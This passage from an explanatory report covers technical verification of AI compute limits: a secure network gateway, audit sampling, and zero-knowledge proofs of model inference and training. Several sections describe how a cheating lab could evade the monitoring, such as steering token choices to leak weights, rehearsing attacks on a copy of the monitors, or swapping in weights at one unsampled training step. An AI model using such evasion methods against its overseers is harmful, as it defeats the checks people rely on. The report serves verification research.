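A splitter can only copy such traffic, so Cankaya and colleagues put an active device on the outside link. This "Secure Gateway Device" takes in every packet, cleans it and sends it on. It replaces port numbers and other freely chosen values with random numbers. If either party chose these numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each party first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them at fixed times, so that the gaps between them carry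 no information.

The worst remaining leak is in the answers themselves. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a Prover could steer those choices to spell out a secret. Re-running the model exposes most of this steering, but current methods have to tolerate small differences between runs, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues apply this to 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

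200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits per second.

At that rate, a terabyte would leak out in under three days. That is more than enough for the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits each. This worst case assumes that the chips work at full capacity and the Prover controls every answer, but it means that the gateway alone can't yet guarantee that a secretly trained model stays inside. Faking server crashes at chosen moments would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

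The gateway is also useless if the Prover can get data out another way. Servers can send signals by radio, sound or fluctuations in their power supply, and someone could carry out a disk. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, which also published Cankaya's draft, proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. Cankaya thinks limiting hidden signals to less than a few kilobits per second is far more practical than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, leaking a terabyte would take more than 250 years, although the answer to a short question would still get through.

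### How much of the gateway exists

So far the gateway is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much. They argue that the gap reflects slow software and point to faster versions of the individual parts. Other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits per second. Twelve hashing circuits could together process 410 gigabits per second using 13% of an FPGA costing about $4,000.

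These precedents make the speed plausible, but they don't show that cross-checks between two hostile parties would work, because each of the earlier cleaning devices had a single owner trusted by everyone. The most advanced one, according to Cankaya, was a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has yet built such a device directly into the circuits of an FPGA.

The records would be large but affordable to store. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the Prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of plaintext for each year of operation, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The Verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage figures assume the most wasteful arrangement, with one token in each packet and one hash for each packet. Hashing 100 packets together would cut the Verifier's storage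 to two petabytes.

However, larger groups require more computation per audit, because the room has to reproduce everything behind a hash to check it. With one hash a month, each check would mean repeating a month of work.

### How many records to open

If a fraction p of the records is false, a record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p. All n records in a sample are true with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

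1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Records opened | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

A Verifier who opens 3,000 records chosen at random and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all the records are false, whether the cluster produced a million records or a trillion. Auditing a very large data centre therefore need not take much more work than auditing a small one.

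A larger cluster makes a run of a given size harder to find. Suppose a lab disguises a secret run of 10^25 FLOP as customer work, and the Verifier picks records to check with probability proportional to the chip time they cover. On the Llama 3.1 405B cluster, where the run takes up about 5% of a year's chip time, 59 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one record from the run. On a cluster ten times as large, the Verifier needs 598 checks for the same chance.

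These numbers hold only if the audit room detects every false record it opens. If it detects only half of them, the Verifier needs about twice as many checks. The formula also covers only work that left a false record. Sampling cannot find a run that never sent anything past a tap, because such a run leaves no record to sample.

### A cheat who must not be caught

Cankaya considers a 95% chance of detection enough, even against a state's best hackers, because he expects the Prover to be what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary, one who will cheat but only if nobody finds out. A covert adversary has to evade the taps, the audits and the guards every time because a single mistake would expose him, while an attacker who doesn't care about exposure can try every method as often as he likes.

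Such a Prover has no reason to cheat if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

For example, if a lab would lose ten times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. If 0.1% of the records are false, the Verifier needs 106 checks to pass 10%, compared with about 3,000 to reach 95%. If the lab cheated every month and the Verifier repeated the 106 checks each time, the chance of catching it within a year would be about 72%.

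The argument depends on the penalty. Within one country, a court can fine a company or bar its executives, and the loss may well exceed the gain from a few months of extra training. Between rival states, the main penalty is that the agreement collapses and the other side resumes training. A government that expects a secret lead to decide the rivalry permanently might accept that risk even with a 90% chance of being caught. Such a government would care most about how early the checks would expose it. The penalty also deters less if a cheat can blame a mismatch on a malfunction.

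Cankaya notes that a state could still practise attacks in secret by building a copy of the monitoring system, then use only the reliable ones. He would rely on guards and random inspections to make the real installation harder to beat than the copy.

### Targets, estimates and prototypes

Cankaya's draft calls for a system that fits existing AI hardware, needs no newly invented components, and can be deployed in weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. People, cameras or sensors must also guard the equipment for as long as it operates, because he doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state from tampering with it in the foreseeable future.

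The first three are targets. The highest cost estimates for taps on the outside, storage and fibre links total about 2%, and the enclosures and sensors would add at most 1% more. A full set would meet the 10% target but might miss the 1% one, even before the parties pay for the audit room and the guards. Taps on the outside link alone would cost far less than either target allows. The timetable is the least certain of the three. Companies already sell splitters and FPGA cards, but the power-line filters that secure facilities use today are low-volume products, assembled and tested mostly by hand.

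The other parts of the design depend on guarding the site. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cables and everyone who enters, along with random inspections of the splitters and diodes. It does not yet explain how to install the taps securely in a hostile data centre or power them.

Engineers have begun to test individual parts. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Ulyssean built a prototype with physical taps in 2025 and that Amodo Design, an engineering company, did so in 2026. Amodo is also studying whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest links inside a data centre, where the signal changes 53 to 112 billion times a second. Whether taps between servers can be cheap and quick to install depends largely on the answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Amodo, Lucid Computing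 and the research organisation RAND were hiring people in May to develop prototypes of verification systems. At the workshop, a RAND researcher led a session on securely logging a model's inputs and outputs for later sampling.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler alternative that measures how much data passes between servers without inspecting its contents. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked at 700. A limit of one megabyte per second therefore separated training from inference. They tried to evade this limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchanged results only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst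 of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which revealed the training.

The test supports capping the links between groups of chips, but it used only four chips and small models. It did not include reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference and might stay under the limit. The monitor was also software on the Prover's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". Amodo has separately built a prototype that enforces such limits with programmable network cards.

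These tests don't cover the part that matters most between rival states, in which each side's devices check the other's while both try to cheat. Cankaya lists this among the things engineers still have to validate and attack. Cankaya and colleagues think a first trial could run with one server for the model, one FPGA gateway and one server for checking. They expect a few engineers to need several months to build the gateway.

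## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced an output

In Cankaya's design, machines in an audit room repeat a sampled piece of work with the lab's real weights, so both sides have to trust those machines. A zero-knowledge proof could replace this step for one kind of record. If the manifest lists a sequence of hashes as a particular model's answer to a customer, the lab can prove that the model produced that answer. The Verifier checks the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights.

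The lab first publishes a commitment to the weights, W. For a prompt x and a reply y, it then proves that

y = F(W, x),

where F is the model's forward pass, the fixed series of calculations that turns text into the next token.

### Turning a forward pass into equations

Most of a forward pass is matrix multiplication, in which the model combines grids of weights with grids of numbers computed from the prompt. Between the multiplications, the model applies other functions, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Proof systems handle the two kinds of operation differently, but both kinds need exact arithmetic.

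They get it from a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results wrap around when they reach p, so with p = 101, adding 60 and 50 gives 9. Division is also exact. For example, 51 serves as one half because 2 × 51 = 102, which wraps to 1.

A model's weights are decimals, so the lab rounds them to integers that share a scale. At a scale of 1/256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, uses integers from −127 to 127 and a prime of about 2.1 billion. A small prime makes the arithmetic fast, but a dishonest Prover could exploit wrapping. If the prime were 101, for example, 105 would wrap around to 4, and the Prover could pass one off as the other. *Sable* therefore requires a proof that the intermediate values stay within limits that prevent wrapping. Some earlier systems used primes so large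 that this problem did not arise, but their arithmetic was slower.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the lab multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The sum-check method lets a Verifier confirm the claim without repeating the multiplication.

The Verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and uses them to blend the four entries of C into one. The first number blends the rows, in the proportions 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. The second blends the columns, in the proportions 1 − 5 = −4 and 5:

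(−2)(−4)(19) + (−2)(5)(22) + (3)(−4)(43) + (3)(5)(50) = 166.

With p = 101, this is 65. Combining the rows of A and the columns of B in the same proportions gives (7, 8) and (10, 12). If C is correct, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must also equal 65 modulo 101, and it does, because the sum is 166.

To prove that sum, the Prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers, 7 + k and 10 + 2k. Setting k to 0 gives the first term of the sum and setting it to 1 gives the second. The Prover multiplies the lines and sends the result:

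g(k) = (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 70 + 24k + 2k².

The Verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166. It then picks a third random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 198. The Prover opens its commitments to A and B at 4, which gives 11 and 18 as the values of the two lines there. Their product is also 198.

If the Prover claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry of C, the blend would be 181, or 80 in the field. To pass the first check, the Prover would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two of the 101 possible points, so the last check would catch the lie at least 98% of the time. Solberg draws his random numbers from a field with about 2^124 elements, which makes the chance of missing a lie negligible.

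For two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the middle step repeats 12 times and halves the number of terms in the sum each time. Multiplying the matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the Prover's extra work grows only with the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix. Proving matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in running a model, therefore adds relatively little work.

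The Verifier doesn't need to see C either. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the Prover can turn a claim about one layer's output into a claim about that layer's input, and repeat this for every layer, starting from the reply and ending at the prompt.

The values 11 and 18 reveal some information about A and B. A zero-knowledge version would hide such values behind random masks, but Solberg has not yet built that version. He calculates that someone could recover every weight from about 19,000 of his proofs, so he recommends his system only for models whose weights are already public.

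### Looking up the other functions

Softmax uses exponentials, which have no simple equation in a finite field. The Prover relies instead on a public table that lists every permitted input with its output, and proves that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose it used row 3 twice and row 5 once. For a random number Z, it shows that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5).

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each row, multiplied by the number of times that row is used. If the table has five rows and the Prover invents a sixth, the left side gains a term 1/(Z − 6) that no term on the right can match.

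A Prover can get around this in a small field, because p copies of the false term add up to p/(Z − 6), which is zero. One of Solberg's proofs, for a text of 16,384 tokens, makes 720 billion lookups, over 300 times his prime, so he splits them into batches of at most about a billion. Lookups, commitments and checks on individual values take up almost all of the Prover's work.

A model generates its reply one token at a time, but a proof can cover all the tokens at once. The Prover can run the prompt and the finished reply through the model together and check that each token is the one the model would have chosen at that point.

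### From GPT-2 to Llama 4

The first systems to prove language model inference handled only small models. ZKML, published in 2024, translated models the size of GPT-2 into the equations of a general-purpose proof system. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than ZKML. zkLLM, published in 2024, took under 15 minutes to prove inference on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. But Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkLLM covers only parts of the process, such as softmax. They claim that DeepProve is the first system to prove every token of a reply efficiently from start to finish.

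On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that works on a far larger model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. Maverick has about 400 billion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 17 billion of them. The prover loads the weights one layer at a time, so it needs only one H100 and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

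The lab spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. FlashProve then proves about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve's proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and the Verifier needs about 17 seconds to check it on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

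Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for serving models. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at once and works only for mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

A FlashProve proof may also cover less than a customer would assume. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one token per request. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, but Solberg notes that this option uses a looser test, which doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice. A reply that the provider cuts short also passes, as a shorter reply.

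The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. A slow verifier written in Lean agreed with the fast C++ one on every test proof. However, Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and someone still has to compare them by hand. This would matter between rival governments, because a state that found a mismatch might be able to forge proofs that pass.

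| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2.6 | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion weights per token | 110 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 41–65 | No |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53–77 (company's claim) | Company's claim |

The teams used different hardware, so their speeds can be compared only roughly. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adjusted for model size and text length. He got 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight and token for FlashProve, counting only the weights a token uses, and 0.48 to 0.75 for his own system on Qwen2.5. These results are close enough to make FlashProve's speed credible, even though its figure includes the time spent hiding the weights and his does not.

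Attestable's figures are harder to assess. The company announced $20 million in funding in August and said it had solved a problem that others considered impossible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable has not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The company calls the results alpha.

In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build separate proofs for a model's basic operations, which engineers can combine for different architectures. This could help overcome FlashProve's restriction to one type of model. They say their proofs are smaller and take less computation to check than those of earlier systems.

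### Proving the model that actually runs

FlashProve proves what output an integer version of the model would have produced. Labs normally serve models using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, and choose tokens partly at random. When Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position.

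According to Solberg, the integer model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in a thousand times, even at the lower rate. An honest lab that served its usual model would therefore fail an exact check almost every time.

One solution is to serve the integer model to customers. Solberg tried this with Qwen2.5-32B. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original. In batches of 32 requests, it produced 213 tokens per second, while a standard 8-bit floating-point version produced 366. Part of the speed gap comes from the integer version's less polished software, so it may shrink.

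*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a method that leaves the lab's serving software unchanged. After the model replies, the Prover commits to a trace of the calculation and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct, allowing for the rounding error of each operation. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

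Song's default settings guarantee only that less than half of the computation is wrong. That may be enough to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but it is a serious weakness for verifying a compute limit, because a lab could skip 40% of the work behind its declared replies and use the freed compute for secret training. Tightening the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

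### The cost of proving a sample

A Verifier who wants to deter cheating does not need a proof of every reply. The added cost is

share of requests proved × cost of a proof relative to serving.

If the lab proves one request in 10,000, and each proof takes 70 to 95 times as much compute as serving the request, the proofs add 0.7% to 0.95% to the lab's serving compute.

The estimate of 70 to 95 is probably too high for services that generate long replies, because it compares proving with processing a prompt, which models do much faster than generating text. In Solberg's tests, a proof took about 23 milliseconds per token for both prompts and replies. The standard 8-bit version generated a token about every 1.8 milliseconds in batches of 32, so proving a reply token took only about 12 times as long as generating it.

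A large lab could prove an even smaller share. In the earlier example, finding a secret run of 10^25 FLOP on a cluster ten times the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B took 598 checks. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 598 requests of 1,024 tokens in about an hour and a half. Proofs for a model that uses more weights per token would take longer, but they would still cost very little compared with the cluster.

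As with the tap records, the Verifier must choose the sample only after the lab has committed to all its replies. FlashProve suits this because it generates the proof after the reply. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that a customer may therefore receive a tampered answer before anyone detects it. This delay matters much less to a Verifier who audits a compute limit weeks later.

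But because the sample could include any request, the lab would have to serve every request with a model whose outputs it can prove. If that requires an integer model, Solberg's figures suggest the lab would lose about 40% of its throughput, far more than it would lose to generating the proofs.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the computation needed for each check. Their prover commits to the whole calculation with a Merkle tree and opens a few values along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds rather than minutes but gives less certainty. They recommend it for repeated audits and for provers who face a penalty if caught cheating, much like Cankaya's covert adversary.

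### What a proved reply adds to a compute limit

These proofs are most useful for rules about which models a lab may run. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes that labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A lab could commit to a model's weights in January and prove in October that a sampled reply came from those weights. Anthropic suggests that FlashProve could help regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models. Ticong points out that the Verifier must get the commitment from a trusted source other than the provider. Under an approval scheme, this could be the body that examined the model.

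Exact proofs could also narrow the worst leak in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, in which a lab steers token choices to carry secret data. Unlike re-running, Solberg's proof allows no small differences, and it fixes the random choices in advance with a number the customer supplies. As long as the lab cannot control that number, each prompt has only one valid reply, so any steered reply in the sample would fail. FlashProve does not check random choices, and its looser test would leave some room for steering.

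A proof does not establish where or when the computation took place. Song says his proof is about whether the provider holds a valid trace, "not about which GPU executed what". A lab could produce its declared replies on hidden machines and use the declared cluster for training. The Verifier therefore still needs the taps, or something like them, to connect the proved replies to particular chips.

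Whether the proofs are worth the computation they require depends on whom the labs can trust. Under one government, an auditor could hold the weights and re-run a sampled request with about as much compute as it took to serve. Between rival governments, the proof has the advantage that the Verifier can check it in its own country on its own processors. But a FlashProve Verifier also needs the prompt and the reply, so the lab would have to show its customers' text to a foreign government or extend the proof to hide the text.

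The proof also doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP produces the same kind of commitment as one trained with 10^24. Because FlashProve reveals the architecture, the Verifier can work out N, the number of weights, in the formula C = 6 × N × D. But it still doesn't know D, the number of training tokens. To establish D without showing its records, the lab would have to prove facts about the training run itself.

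## Zero-knowledge proofs for a whole training run

Meta fed Llama 3.1 405B most of its 15.6 trillion training tokens in batches of 16 million and adjusted the weights after each batch, so training took roughly a million steps. A full proof of the run would show that every step was correct and started from the weights the previous step produced. The Verifier could then calculate D, and therefore the total FLOP, from the number of steps.

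Researchers have so far produced zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training steps only for jobs much smaller than a frontier run. The most detailed plan for a frontier run avoids most of the computation needed for proofs by proving only a small sample of the work.

### Why training is harder to prove

An inference proof covers only the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Every matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one to find the corrections to the weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. These two account for 4 of the 6 FLOP in the formula C = 6 × N × D.

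A procedure called the optimiser then updates the weights. A common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight and combines them using a square root and a division. For a model with 405 billion weights, the lab must update and commit to another 810 billion numbers at each step.

Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in inference, where a lab can serve the same integer model that it proves. If the lab trains in floating-point arithmetic but proves an integer version of the training, small differences in each step carry into the next. The proof would then be for a different run, which ends with different weights.

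The final weights of a training run depend on every step, whereas a verifier can sample customer replies independently because one false reply does not affect the others. Each training step also runs on thousands of chips at once, so a complete proof must cover how those chips exchange and add up their partial results.

### What researchers have proved so far

The earliest practical system handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla et al., 2024) reports a proof of training for such a model on 4 GB of data. The proof took about 4,000 times the computing resources of the training itself.

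Two later systems proved the training of neural networks with about 10 million weights. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second to prove one update of an eight-layer network from a batch of 64 examples. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, which took 22 minutes to prove one update of the image-recognition network VGG-11 from a batch of 16.

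Kaizen is slower partly because each new proof also confirms the previous one. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run up to that point. It is 1.36 MB, and the Verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second, however many steps the run had. But each step takes 22 minutes to prove, so proving a million steps would take about 42 years, even for a network with 40,000 times fewer weights than Llama 3.1 405B.

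*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, earlier titled *zkLoRA*) works on language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but it proves a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation than full training. The lab freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices in each layer. The proof still has to cover a backward pass through the whole model, but the lab updates only a tiny fraction of the numbers. Proving one step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar proof for restricted fine-tuning that can also enforce quotas on the training data. Its guarantee allows for tolerances in the arithmetic.

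| System | What it proved | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One update from 64 examples | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One update from 16 examples, linked to all earlier ones | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One update from a single example | 3–13 billion, almost all frozen | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 for commitments |

The networks and hardware differ too much for a close comparison. Reported figures for Kaizen also vary. A table in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15 minutes a step, citing a later version of the Kaizen paper.

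*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) challenges an estimate it attributes to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving the 68-day training run of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 93,000 years on the same cluster. Baker and colleagues based their own proposals on chips, external monitoring devices and people instead.

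Proofs have become faster since then, at least for inference, where FlashProve achieves an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Even if engineers could prove training with the same overhead, a lab would need 70 to 95 more clusters of the same size to keep up with the run, so a practical scheme has to leave most of the run unproved.

### Committing to the run before it starts

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Before training, the lab writes a specification of one complete training step. It lists the layers and their sizes, the optimiser, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, and the seeds that determine the order of the data. The lab keeps this file secret and publishes a single commitment to it, the dataset and the starting weights:

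commitment = H(H(specification), root of the data, root of the starting weights).

H is a hash function and each root is a Merkle root, so the lab can later open a single text or weight.

The specification works with a zkVM, a system that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The program is a public checker that reads the secret specification, confirms that it matches the commitment, and tests pieces of the training against it. The same checker works for any dense model, so the Verifier can study its code without learning the architecture. However, the published records reveal the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

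### Hashing the work during training

At every step, the lab's chips hash six grids of numbers in each layer, producing a Merkle root for each grid: the layer's input and output, the output of its attention calculation, and the three grids that go into that calculation. For the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, that makes 756 Merkle roots per step. Each step's record includes a hash of the previous record, so the lab can't change one record without changing every later one.

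A random number determines the sample. To keep the sample unpredictable, the Verifier commits to the number before training begins and reveals it only after signing the last record at the end of the run.

The lab also has to keep enough data to answer the Verifier. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing the weights from 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster. Storing them from all million steps would take 810,000 terabytes. The lab could instead recreate old steps exactly from occasional checkpoints, or the Verifier could divide the run into short windows and check each one before the lab deletes that window's data.

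### Tying the records to real machines

All these hashes come from the lab, which could invent a consistent set of records for a small run while its chips did something else. To prevent this, taps on the links between servers make their own hashes of the messages that pass through. If one server sends a result to another during training, the same number must be in both the data the lab hashed and the data the tap hashed.

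Taps use the hash function SHA-256, which ordinary hardware computes quickly but which requires about 7,500 equations per block of data inside a proof. The lab uses Poseidon, which requires only about 75 equations but is far too slow on ordinary hardware to keep up with a cluster's network.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a physical tap that the auditor owns. They would accept programmable network cards at first, because data centres can install these sooner, but the Verifier would have to trust the cards' manufacturer and attested software. The security argument also assumes that nobody tampers with the tap or sets it up to help the lab cheat. Rival governments would therefore first need something like Cankaya's system of cross-checked devices.

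### Proving the opening step and a sample of the rest

The first proof shows that the lab's machines can run the committed specification. The Verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the lab performs one complete training step on them from the starting weights. The lab then proves that the examples belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification, but the proof doesn't cover later steps.

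The verifier picks a training step, a grid of numbers from that step, and random entries in the grid. Suppose one entry is the result of multiplying a row of 16,384 inputs by a column of 16,384 weights. The lab loads the weights from that step, repeats the work on its own chips, and gives the verifier the row, the column and the result. The verifier confirms that all three match the hashes made during training, then repeats the multiplications and additions in the committed order, rounding as the chip does.

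Proving each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, so proving one entry in the grid takes about 1.5 million. With a batch of 2,048 tokens, the grid has 33.6 million entries, and proving them all would take about 5 × 10^13 equations. The sum-check method that makes inference proofs fast doesn't help, because it combines the numbers in a different order from the chip. The rounding would differ, and the check would reject correct results. The lab therefore proves only a sample of 4,605 entries.

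The Verifier sees none of these numbers. The zkVM combines many small proofs into a single file of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

### Keeping count of FLOP

To enforce a compute cap, the lab adds the cap to its opening commitment. Each proof then carries a running total, F, of the FLOP used by step t:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, where F(t) must not exceed the cap.

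The checker calculates the FLOP in each step from the secret specification. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 million tokens in every step, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^7) ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step.

After 975,000 steps, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The lab could therefore prove that the run stayed below 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which a rival could not confirm from the chips and dates alone. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the lab could not produce a valid proof for any step after about the 257,000th, roughly a quarter of the way through the run.

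The addition costs almost nothing to prove. It is also the easy part. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the counter simply multiplies that amount by the number of steps, so the total is only as reliable as the specification and the step count. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider how a lab might understate either one:

| What the lab hides | What gives it away | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
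| Wider layers | The committed weights have the wrong shape | One opening |
| Extra layers | The hashes from the last declared layer don't match the model's output | One proof |
| Twice the declared data | Half the steps use text from outside the dataset | Seven openings for 99% detection |
| 10% more data | One step in 11 uses text from outside the dataset | 49 openings for 99% detection |
| Extra steps | The taps record more exchanges between servers than the lab declared | A simple count |

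Checking only for these would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. This is a good argument for using the design to check compute caps in particular, because large amounts of extra computation leave traces in many places.

The table leaves out compute spent elsewhere on training the run's starting weights. The opening commitment fixes those weights but doesn't show that they were random. A lab could secretly spend 10^25 FLOP training a model, commit to the result as its starting weights, and begin the count at zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat proof of where the weights came from as a future upgrade. One approach would be to generate the starting weights from a public random number, using a procedure that the parties would have to specify exactly.

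The lab could also replace the weights halfway through the run. Every update would be genuine except the one where the swap happened. Whether the Verifier detects the swap depends on which updates it samples.

### What a sample can miss

The choice of 4,605 entries comes from the same formula as the sampling of tap records. If 1% of the entries in a grid are false, the chance of missing them all is

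(1 − 0.01)^4,605 ≈ 10^−20.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 1%:

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples include one |
|---|---|
| 1% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 37% |
| One entry in 33.6 million | 0.014% |

The proof therefore shows only that nearly all of a grid is correct. To have the same 10^−20 chance of missing errors in 0.01% of entries, the lab would have to prove about 460,000 entries, which would take about 100 times as much work.

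For a compute cap, this weakness may not matter much within a single step, because a lab that used a larger model or more data would change far more than 0.01% of the numbers. Even if only 0.01% of the entries were false at every step, checking the affected grid in ten different steps would still give a 99% chance of finding one. A few altered entries matter more for a rule about what a model learns, since a small edit might change the model's behaviour.

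The bigger problem is that the Verifier checks only a sample of the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the steps are false, checking 1,000 random steps would miss all the false ones only about four times in 100,000. But a lab that swaps in secretly trained weights needs just one false step. In a run of a million steps, 1,000 checks have a 0.1% chance of including that step, however many entries the Verifier examines in each. The paper acknowledges that a single, well-chosen bad step would probably escape detection.

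A Kaizen-style proof that covers every step would close this gap, and the paper names it as a possible upgrade, but it would require much of the computation that sampling avoids. For now, the design can show that a lab carried out most of a declared run. It can't rule out that the final model's abilities came from another run, so the Verifier must also check for secret training on other machines.

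### The estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimates on a training run of the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' results exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Tests on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Projection from partial tests |
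| Proofs of sampled work | $326,000 | Calculation |
| Storing recent weights | $50,000 a year | Calculation |
| Opening proof on a small batch | $1,000 | Calculation |

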